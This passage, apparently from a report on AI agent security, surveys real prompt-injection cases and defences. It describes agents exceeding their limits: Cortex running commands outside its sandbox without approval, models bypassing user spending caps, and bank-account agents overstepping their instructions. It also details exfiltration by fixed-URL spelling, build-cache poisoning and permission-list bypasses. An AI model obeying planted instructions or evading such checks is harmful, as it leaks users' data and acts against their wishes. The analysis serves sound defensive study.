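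Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview that same month, is an agent that works with the user's files. By default it could connect only to a short list of domains, a precaution against this kind of theft. Willison (2026) relays how the security company PromptArmor got around it. The list included Anthropic's own programming interface, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. The planted text contained an access key for the attacker's account. The agent used that key to upload the files it had access to, and the attacker could then download them.

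Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described the same route in 2025, using planted text to make Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it through Anthropic's file service. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* later combined the file service with a link that carried invisible instructions and a flaw in claude.com that redirected visitors elsewhere. The attack worked in a default session with no connected tools. According to VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*, Anthropic had fixed the injection by the time Oasis published but was still working on the other flaws. Willison's post about Cowork mentions no fix.

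Lists of approved domains are still useful, because without one the agent could have sent files to any server. But a list only restricts which domain a request goes to, not whose account it reaches. A developer who approves a domain is trusting every function on it that stores or forwards data, and every customer who can use those functions. A check on the account would have stopped the Cowork attack, because the user's agent has no reason to use a stranger's access key.

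### Objects that the attacker can also read

Data can also get out without a request to any outside server if the model can write to something the attacker can read.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a leak like this in Google's Gemini assistant, which can read and edit the user's calendar. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asks Gemini about their schedule, Gemini reads the invitation. Following the instructions, it writes a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gives the victim an innocuous answer. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. Google confirmed the finding and fixed the flaw.

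A filter on web addresses would not have caught this, because creating calendar events is one of Gemini's normal functions. Whether the new event exposed private data depended on the calendar's sharing settings, which someone had chosen for other reasons, perhaps years earlier.

Users don't always know that a shared object exists. ChatGPT runs each session's code in its own container, a small isolated environment. Containers have no direct internet access, and those belonging to different accounts can't communicate. But they sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to one internal service that supplied packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security company Check Point found that any container could attach text to an item in this service, and any other container could read it.

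Check Point used the service both to send a task to the victim's ChatGPT session and to get the results back. The victim opened a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker, which told ChatGPT to check the service for a task while answering the next ordinary message. The task was to read the victim's connected Gmail account and leave the results on the service, where the attacker's own ChatGPT session collected them. If the data was too large for one item, the sending container split it and the receiving container reassembled it. According to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only sign in the victim's window was a small note that ChatGPT had talked to Gmail. OpenAI took the service out of use.

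### A choice among ready-made links

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to stop models from putting secrets into web addresses by limiting their ability to compose addresses. Researchers got around both restrictions using the same method.

OpenAI's rule followed an attack called ShadowLeak, which Radware reported in June 2025. A planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find private data in the victim's Gmail and visit a web address that contained the data. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or their company's computer logs, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August.

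After that, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as it had received it, even if told to add something. Radware reported a way around this to OpenAI on 26 September and named the new set of attacks ZombieAgent. The planted email contains a ready-made address for each letter, each digit, and the space. The model finds the secret, converts it to lowercase, and opens the addresses that spell it out, one per character. The rule doesn't block these requests because each address is exactly as the email supplied it.

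The information is in the choice of address. One choice among 37 equally likely addresses carries log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A secret of 16 characters drawn from the same 37 contains 16 × 5.21, or about 83 bits, so it takes 16 requests. The attacker can trade the length of the list against the number of requests:

| Fixed addresses supplied | Bits per request | Requests for a 16-character secret |
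|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84 |
| 37 (one per character) | 5.2 | 16 |
| 1,369 (one per pair of characters) | 10.4 | 8 |
| 1,874,161 (one per group of four) | 20.8 | 4 |

Requests may arrive out of order, so Radware also made a version in which each address identifies both a character and its position. To cover 16 positions, the attacker supplies 16 addresses for each letter and digit, 576 in all, and sorts the requests afterwards. Converting everything to lowercase loses the capitals in a password, but another 26 addresses would preserve them.

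So forbidding altered addresses reduced how much data each address could leak, but didn't stop the leak. An altered address can carry a whole paragraph, while a fixed one from Radware's list carries a single character. This protects long documents, because a model that opened a thousand addresses in a row would be slow and conspicuous. But an attacker can still steal a password, a sign-in code or a person's name, and these can be worth more than the documents.

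Limiting the number of requests would help more. With 37 permitted addresses, ten requests reveal about ten characters. But the application must also limit the length of the list, and even one permitted address can reveal one bit, because the model can either open it or not.

Radware also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the theft would continue in later conversations. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, but Radware's timeline doesn't include details of the fix. SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) covered the public disclosure on 8 January.

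When Anthropic released its web_fetch tool to developers in September 2025, its documentation warned that using the tool on untrusted input alongside sensitive data "poses data exfiltration risks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). To reduce the danger, Anthropic allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced this rule, so no prompt could override it.

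But the rule had an exception that let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul, a security researcher, published an attack that used this exception. He built a website for a fictitious coffee shop that showed Claude a page of links, one for each letter, and asked it to navigate to its user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Each link led to another page of letters. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it would have seen nothing odd. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026).

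In Paul's version, the site generated each page when Claude requested it, so it had to offer only 26 addresses at a time. Listing an address for every possible ten-letter name in advance would take 26¹⁰ addresses, about 141 trillion, which is too many for any email. Each choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits, and the address of the final page contains the whole name.

*The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, stresses that web_fetch can make only requests intended for reading, and that these were enough to send the data out.

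Anthropic replied that it had already identified the problem internally, and paid no bounty. It fixed the problem by preventing web_fetch from following links found on fetched pages, so Claude can no longer use this tool to browse from one page to the next. Claude can still choose among search results, so in principle an attacker who got enough pages into the search index could still receive a message one choice at a time. That would be considerably harder to arrange than a website with 26 links on each page.

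### Cutting the outlets with ordinary code

Each of these fixes closed one path after someone had reported it. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, instead closes many paths in advance. OpenAI announced it for organisations on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) and extended it to personal accounts in an update on 4 June.

The mode restricts what the surrounding program will do for the model, which remains as easy to manipulate as before. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not display images in its regular answers or retrieve them from the web. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user, are unavailable. Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't access the network, and ChatGPT can't download files to analyse.

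This would have blocked most of the outlets above. An image address is useless to the attacker if the window doesn't load images. Radware's 37 addresses wouldn't work if ChatGPT read stored copies of the pages, because the attacker's server would get no request showing which page the model chose. This works however long the list of addresses is, so it is a much stronger remedy than checking each one.

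Willison approves of the design. He argues that the only solution to the trifecta is to remove one of its parts, and that the route by which data leaves is by far the easiest part to restrict without making the application much less useful. He particularly likes that ordinary code enforces the restrictions, since an attacker who can mislead one model can often mislead a second model guarding it. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

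Lockdown Mode considerably limits what users can do. Search results may be out of date or missing, and users lose the features that do the most work unattended. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also blocks live access to outside services on personal accounts, and actions that change things in them, where these conflict with its protections. A mail assistant under such rules probably couldn't find the latest flight number and forward it. OpenAI says the mode isn't intended for everyone and recommends it to people and organisations that handle sensitive data. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more practical but leaves that chat exposed.

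For organisations, which often can't work without connected apps, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI ranks the risks for them. It advises against allowing any action in an app they don't trust, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data directly, but it can give ChatGPT private data that then gets out by another route.

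This is good advice, but the Gemini leak shows why it is hard to follow. An administrator who allows ChatGPT to create calendar events has to know who can see each calendar. Unlike the ban on live web requests, which is the same for every customer, this judgment depends on sharing settings that employees may change at any time.

OpenAI says on its help page that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and that risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't stop planted text in a stored web page or an uploaded file from making an answer wrong.

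In an earlier version of its FAQ, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, OpenAI said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become one. In the current version, OpenAI calls it a known security risk whenever an AI system processes untrusted content.

OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode deterministic, which is accurate for the features it disables. If the program won't load images, planted text can't make it do so. But the mode can guarantee that private data stays private only if it disables every feature that could let data out. Check Point's leak ran through a service inside OpenAI's own network, so a ban on requests leaving that network wouldn't have stopped it. To include that service in the list of disabled features, whoever wrote the list would have had to know that a package service could also be used to pass messages.

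Other vendors' controls have had the same weakness. Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across a company's Jira tickets and Confluence documents, and organisations can restrict its web searches. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows tickets and documents reaching an attacker's logs despite those restrictions. An administrator who turns off web search may reasonably believe that data can no longer get out, but web search is only one of several routes.

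Broad switches help because patches for individual leaks arrive late. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August 2026 that one crafted link could make Rovo send out company data. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw. That same month, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another leak in Microsoft Copilot, which used malicious links and planted memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The newsletter tl;dr sec notes that Varonis had told Microsoft about it in December 2025 and that the patches shipped on 18 August. Users couldn't have installed a fix themselves during those eight months because the flaw was on Microsoft's servers. Turning off the outlets that data can leave through is one of the few precautions a customer can take before the vendor has fixed a leak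 or learned of it.

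## How a manipulated model misuses its tools

Closing the outlets for private data prevents leaks, but a manipulated assistant can still use tool calls to change things outside the conversation. It can send a false invoice, delete files or run a stranger's program.

### Whose authority a tool call uses

*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), a post by the security researcher Adnan Khan, records a tool call made by a manipulated model. As a test, Khan planted an instruction that led Claude to call its shell tool with a command, a time limit and a description of the command's purpose. A manipulated model writes this description as well as the command. Here, Claude described the command as installing a helper package, so anyone who relied on the description would have seen only routine maintenance.

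The program then decides whether to run the request. It may check only that the arguments have the right form, or it may also apply fixed rules, consult another model or ask the user. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked the user by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

If the request passes, the program carries it out with credentials the model may never see. Many services issue these through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise an application to act in their account without giving it their password. The application receives a token and attaches it to each request. When ChatGPT still had plugins (tools from outside developers), Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 445 approved ones. Of these, 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on the user's behalf.

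A manipulated model's request passes the receiving service's checks because the token is valid and permits the requested action. The service has no access to the conversation, so it can't tell whether the token's owner wanted the action or a stranger's email prompted it, and it records the action under the owner's name.

A service can still limit what a login may do. In November 2026, Fong reported in *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown* that large American banks had found AI agents logging in with passwords that customers had given them, and had reduced such logins to read-only access. Fong describes agents that exceeded their instructions, not ones manipulated by an attacker, but read-only access stops both kinds from moving the customer's money.

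### Wrong actions, wrong arguments and foreign code

The simplest loss of integrity is a wrong action, meaning a tool call that no authorised person wanted. For example, the mail assistant sends an invoice that its owner never requested. The owner might notice, because the message appears in the sent mail.

An expected action with a wrong argument is harder to spot than an unexpected action. If a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier and text in the supplier's email has changed the account number, the user still sees the payment they expected. Limits on arguments, such as a maximum amount, reduce the damage only if the agent can't change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

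In the third kind of loss, the model runs code that the attacker supplied. The attacker has to mislead the model into making only one tool call, because the code then behaves the same way every time, whatever the model does next. The code can do anything the operating system lets the agent's process do, including things for which the agent has no tool.

A flaw in Manus, a general-purpose agent that can read its user's Gmail, shows that reading an email can lead an agent to run code contained in it. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the security company Salt Labs emailed Manus disguised program code. Manus ran the code, apparently while trying to decode the message for display, and warned the owner about the email only afterward. Manus's makers have since fixed the flaw.

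### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors and, as a separate version, on the command line. On 21 December 2025, soon after Cline reached five million installs, its developers added an automatic helper to the project's GitHub page. Whenever anyone opened an issue (a public bug report or request), GitHub started a temporary machine on which Claude read the issue and responded. Claude's prompt contained the issue's title exactly as its author had typed it.

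Claude's tools on that machine included a shell, so a stranger's title could lead it to run commands. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository. In every attempt, Claude installed a package from a source he controlled. A package can include a script that runs during installation, and Claude had no chance to inspect that script.

Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, published on Cline's blog, that the helper could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the source code. Khan found only one secret directly within its reach, the access key for Claude.

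But the helper shared a build cache with the rest of the project. GitHub's cache holds files that builds reuse, such as downloaded libraries, and any automated job on a repository's default branch can read and write to it, even if the job's configuration doesn't mention the cache. A job without special permission can't overwrite or delete an existing entry, but once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest. An attacker in control of the helper's machine could therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine files were deleted, then save altered ones under the same names. GitHub had unintentionally made this much easier a month earlier, on 20 November, when it began deleting the excess immediately instead of once every 24 hours.

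At about 2:00 UTC each morning, another job built a test version of Cline using libraries from the cache. This job held the tokens for publishing Cline, so any altered code in the cache could steal them when the job ran it. The same tokens could also publish full releases, so those were at risk even though the job that built them didn't use the cache. Two of the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher. The third, the npm registry, ties it to a package, and Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

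Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to get an answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the helper within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. They checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed one. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

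At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line Cline. It differed from the previous release only by an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan found no malicious code and no theft of user data, and the editor extensions weren't affected. The harm was small because the intruder chose to add a legitimate program. An installation script runs with the user's permissions, so it could have installed malware instead.

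How the intruder obtained the token is less certain. Khan found signs of altered cache files in builds that failed between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything. He thinks the triage helper is the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also describes the method of theft as unconfirmed. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* more definitely attributes the theft to a bug hunter who found Khan's test before Khan published it and used it against the helper. Rizwan explains the incident the same way, though he describes what an attacker could do at each step, not what this one did. The compromise therefore probably began with prompt injection.

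### Counting authority across connected systems

The helper's authority included everything that other systems would do with its output. Its own permissions allowed little more than answering bug reports, so someone who reviewed only those would have underestimated what it could do.

| Component | What it could do by itself | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Triage helper | Run commands on a temporary machine, read the code, write to issues | Files in the shared cache |
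| Build cache | Store files for other jobs | Code that ran in the nightly build |
| Nightly build | Publish test versions | The publishing tokens |
| Publishing tokens | Publish any version | Software on users' computers |

To measure an agent's authority, a developer has to list everything the agent can write to, then everything that reads from those places, then everything those readers can change, and continue until nothing new appears. Hardy's compiler became dangerous when somebody granted a permission elsewhere, and Cline's helper became easier to exploit because GitHub had changed how it cleared a cache. The developer therefore has to redo the list when a connected system changes, which is difficult when another company runs that system.

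Rizwan concludes that running an LLM that has shell access and processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is the worst-case assumption described earlier, and Rizwan's company had just suffered from ignoring it.

Khan recommended taking the shell and file-writing tools away from the helper, keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing tokens, and publishing test versions under a separate identity. The first two would have kept the tokens safe from this attack. The third would have limited a thief to publishing test versions. Cline removed the helper altogether and stopped using caches in its publishing jobs. It also abandoned long-lived npm tokens, so there is no longer one to steal.

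### Lists of safe commands

Cline's helper ran commands without asking anyone, but a coding agent on a developer's own computer usually asks for permission first. To avoid constant requests, its program may keep a list of commands that it treats as safe and runs without asking. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the database company Snowflake, had such a list when it was released on 2 February 2026. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes a way around the list, which the security company reported to Snowflake three days after the release.

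Cortex split each line the model proposed into commands and compared them with its list of safe commands. If all of them were safe, it ran the line without asking the user. But the check overlooked commands inside a process substitution, a shell construct that lets one command read another's output as if it were a file. A line that began with a harmless command for displaying text could therefore use the construct to download and run the attacker's program. PromptArmor hid an instruction to run such a line in the README of a public code repository, which the user then asked Cortex about.

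Users could also turn on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections available to commands. However, the model could set a flag to run a command outside the sandbox. The flag was meant for legitimate commands that needed wider access, and Cortex relied on the user's approval to prevent misuse. Because the faulty check had already accepted the line, Cortex ran it outside the sandbox without asking for approval.

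The downloaded program found the login tokens that Cortex had stored and used them to copy the victim's databases and then delete the tables. Users can restrict the role Cortex uses for queries, but this would not have stopped the attack, because Cortex still held the user's full access. In one run, the main agent warned the user not to run a malicious command that a subordinate agent had already run.

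MITRE's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), the official record, scores the flaw at 8.3 out of ten and rates its effects on confidentiality and integrity as high. The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's attempts. Snowflake's *CVE-2026-6442* accurately describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and model-dependent", but this offers little reassurance because a planted file stays in place for everyone who asks about that repository. Snowflake released a fix on 28 February, and Snowflake and PromptArmor both disclosed the flaw on 16 March.

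Snowflake corrected the check, but better parsing can't fully fix lists like this, because the effect of a command depends on more than its text. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for which commands it could run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that began with the name of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so such a rule permits practically everything.

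Even a narrow permission rule can let in an attacker's code. Willison pointed out in March 2026 that Anthropic's automatic permission check allowed Claude to install packages a project already listed. If the project doesn't specify exact versions, an attacker who takes over one of those packages can deliver code through the permitted command, as had happened that morning to users of the LiteLLM library. Willison doesn't trust lists of safe commands at all and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything the process running it is allowed to do.

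### How one loss becomes the other

A wrong action can expose data. Chat with Code, an early ChatGPT plugin, let ChatGPT work with the user's GitHub account. When a user had ChatGPT read a web page built by Embrace The Red, the page made ChatGPT call the plugin and change all the user's private repositories to public. The plugin acted with the user's login, so the attack worked even though the web page had no access to GitHub.

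In this attack, ChatGPT changed who was allowed to read the private code, and the attacker could then have downloaded it like anyone else. The code did not pass through an image address or an email, so a developer who checks only where an application can send data would miss this kind of leak. Any tool that can change permissions, create public links or add members to a group can also leak data.

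OpenAI's plugin store rules already required plugins to ask the user before taking an action, but the Chat with Code plugin didn't. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that OpenAI removed it after a user posted that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue unprompted, apparently by accident. OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, whose developers can set a flag that makes ChatGPT ask for confirmation. Rehberger notes that the developer has to decide which actions need it.

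A later attack on GitHub's official connector for AI agents used the same kind of combined access. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner put instructions in an issue on a public repository. The agent that read them could also read the user's private repositories and propose changes to public ones. Proposing changes is an ordinary part of programming, but a public proposal that contains private information leaks that information. If the agent's login had covered only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to disclose.

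Losses of confidentiality become losses of integrity when the stolen data is a credential. The Cline intruder needed only one short token to publish software under the company's name, and the Cortex attack used stored tokens to delete data. A credential also works outside the application. Somebody used Cline's npm token when the helper had already been gone for eight days. After a suspected manipulation, an operator therefore has to replace every secret the agent could have reached and, as Cline's mistake shows, test whether the old ones still work.

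### What researchers have found in the wild

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, but planted instructions also exist on ordinary websites. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) presents examples that the security company Forcepoint found on ten live sites.

Five of the ten instructions would need an agent with tools or secrets to work. One contains a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and steps for completing the payment. Another is meant to direct donations to a particular payment page. The other three are instructions to provide an access key, visit a site's administration page, and delete a directory that Sewani thinks holds backups. The remaining five are meant only to change what an assistant writes, by making it refuse to answer, recommend a site or credit an author.

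Sewani's evidence doesn't support his conclusion that each case of indirect prompt injection, which he calls "actively weaponized", ends in a real action. He shows the text on the pages, but no agent that obeyed it and no victim who lost anything. Some of the examples also look more like jokes or protests than crimes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows", and a third is under a label that includes "AI funnies". The request for an access key also contains the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise.

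Forcepoint's system searched for stock phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Sewani acknowledges that security articles quote the same phrases, so many matches are harmless. A more careful attacker would avoid these phrases, as Ravia's team did in EchoLeak. Forcepoint's ten examples are therefore weak evidence of how common such text is. Google searched much more widely that month, using a collection of two to three billion crawled pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But a count of pages measures only attempts, and the damage also depends on which agents read those pages and what the agents are allowed to do.

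Later reports add little evidence of damage from planted text. On 20 May, Willison wrote that the major disaster he expects in agent security still hadn't happened. In June, he noted that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot. The loss was real, but the attackers typed their requests to the chatbot themselves rather than planting text for it to read. The failures at Manus and in the Cornell Tech and Yale study occurred in tests.

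In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported an unusual case in which a well-known company, rather than a criminal or researcher, injected the prompts. As part of its anti-abuse measures, Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It said it would stop. The report does not establish that any agent handed over its data.

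The Cline compromise is the clearest case in this material of a tool-using agent causing actual harm, although there is doubt about its first step. The small number of confirmed losses offers some reassurance about past attacks, but it doesn't limit the damage a future planted instruction could do. Victims may also not recognise an injection when the logs show only activity from their own account.

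### Whether a person can catch it

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each dangerous action. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well this works when it announced that Claude Code would use an automatic check called auto mode by default. In this mode, a separate model, called a classifier, examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Fixed rules apply before the classifier, except those so broad that they would let any code through. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

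For the study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

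Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers in addition to using auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%), and the other 110 would have got past both. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

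The study's limits could skew its result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer would be at work. But the commands were plainly dangerous. An attacker would try to make them look routine, and both the testers and auto mode might then do worse. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it.

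Data from actual use fits the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so approving nearly all of them could be right. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, but they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

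Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he disputes that it is good enough. His reasons are that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and that he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Rehberger has since reported an attack that he says gets harmful code past auto mode 80% of the time.

A person's attention also can't make up for missing information. In Khan's test of the Cline helper, the command named a package to install, and the harmful code was in a script inside it. A careful reviewer could have refused because the source was unfamiliar, but couldn't have seen from the request what would run. Approval is most useful when requests are rare and show everything the person needs to judge them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

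### Restricting files and network access

A sandbox limits the damage without anyone having to judge each command. It uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to restrict which files a process can open and which network addresses it can reach. These restrictions apply both to the agent's own commands and to a program it was tricked into downloading. Willison wants coding agents to run in a sandbox by default because ordinary code enforces its limits, as in Lockdown Mode.

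Rehberger, quoted by Willison, advises running unattended coding agents in such an environment, restricting their outgoing connections and monitoring them. He also recommends keeping home directories, cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines out of the agent's reach. An enforced network restriction would have stopped Cortex from downloading the attacker's program. Keeping tokens out of the sandbox would have prevented the program from stealing them even if it had arrived by another route. Snowflake's sandbox failed because Cortex let the model leave it on request.

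The temporary machine in the Cline case was partly isolated, since it existed only for the job and had no permission to change the source code. But it could write to the cache, and a job with more authority relied on the cache's contents. A sandbox therefore has to cover shared storage as well as the machine itself.

Restrictions also get in the way of ordinary work. A coding agent needs to download packages, and its user may want it to publish the result. An attacker can try to exploit each exception made for this work, as with the approved domains that let stolen files out of Claude Cowork. The developer can reduce this risk by preparing the packages in advance, or by letting the agent build software in one environment and having a person publish it from another.

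A sandbox also does not help when a permitted action causes the harm. The mail assistant must be able to send email, and at the network level, an invoice with the attacker's account number looks the same as a message containing a flight number.

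## How manipulated answers do harm without tools

An application that only writes text can't send an invoice or delete a file, but a person or another program usually acts on what it writes, so someone who manipulates the text can influence those actions. The French technology site Clubic, reporting from a security conference in Monaco, takes the common view that harm stays limited as long as an AI only writes. This is partly right, because a reader can ignore a bad summary. But a reader who believes it may have far more authority to act than any developer would give an assistant, such as an accounts clerk who can pay a supplier or a judge who can dismiss a claim.

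### From a CV to a shortlist

In David C's example, a tool scores CVs for recruiters. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction for the model to approve it, perhaps in white text on a white page.

The recruiter can't see this line, but the model receives it like any other. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for lawyers in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, Sagin explains that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF rather than viewing it as a picture, so the colour, size and position of the text hardly matter.

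The model then returns a score, the program sorts the applicants, and the recruiter opens the CVs at the top. Suppose there are four applicants and two interviews:

| Applicant | Score if nobody hides text | Score if Dev hides text |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 7 | 7 |
| Dev | 5 | 10 |

Ben loses his interview, although his CV and score haven't changed. The recruiter has no reason to open his CV and so no way to notice. Dev may do badly at the interview, but by then Ben has already been rejected. A subtler attacker would ask for a smaller increase in score. If Carla's hidden text had raised her score from 7 to 8.5, she would also have displaced Ben and would probably have seemed a reasonable choice in the interview.

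In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) describes a résumé that the email security company Barracuda lists among its real-world examples. Hidden text in the résumé asked a screening tool for a rating of ten out of ten. Mascellino doesn't report what rating the tool gave.

Blocking the channels through which data can leave does not prevent this kind of attack. No private data leaves the recruiting tool, and the attacker benefits from an answer that goes only to the recruiter. Lockdown Mode blocks many images, links and web requests, but even if the employer blocked all of them, it would still get the same manipulated shortlist.

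### Summaries that vouch for a scam

On 7 October 2026 Barracuda described a phishing email that targeted both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. It had a password-protected attachment, which security software often can't inspect, and gave the recipient the password in the message. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender by reputation.

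This works even if the assistant has no tools, because the recipient opens the attachment. A summary can be more persuasive than the email itself. People have learned to look for an odd sender or a clumsy phrase, and a summary usually leaves these out. It also comes from the user's own assistant, which the user has no obvious reason to distrust.

In another example from Barracuda, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, about a change to a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed the summary would pay the attacker. Barracuda also describes web documentation that could make a coding assistant add a line to a login system that sends passwords elsewhere. The assistant only suggests the code, but a developer who accepts it puts it into the product.

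These findings come from Barracuda, which sells protection against such emails. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. The hidden text in the October email is good evidence that someone tried the attack. But Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no recipient who lost anything because of a summary.

Smarter MSP, an advice site that promotes Barracuda's products, responded to a similar weakness in Google's Gemini by telling companies to train staff to verify every security warning through official channels, whatever its source. This advice is sensible because a warning in an assistant's summary may have come from the email's sender. But it doesn't help when the manipulated summary contains no warning and just makes a dangerous message sound routine.

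### Hidden text in court filings

The best-documented cases come from courts, because judges publish their findings. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, filed documents with instructions in white, three-point type. The instructions, reproduced in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, directed any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird found the text in a motion for default judgment, and notes that it also included an instruction to reverse a clerk's earlier denial of another motion.

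Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper. They believe his order of 6 August is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Connecticut's rules already required people who use AI to verify its output. In the order, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Spader found that this duty doesn't cover someone who manipulates the AI's input. The state's judiciary had imposed the duty to catch unreliable output, such as invented citations, which a careful lawyer can find by looking them up. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other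 side can neither see nor answer.

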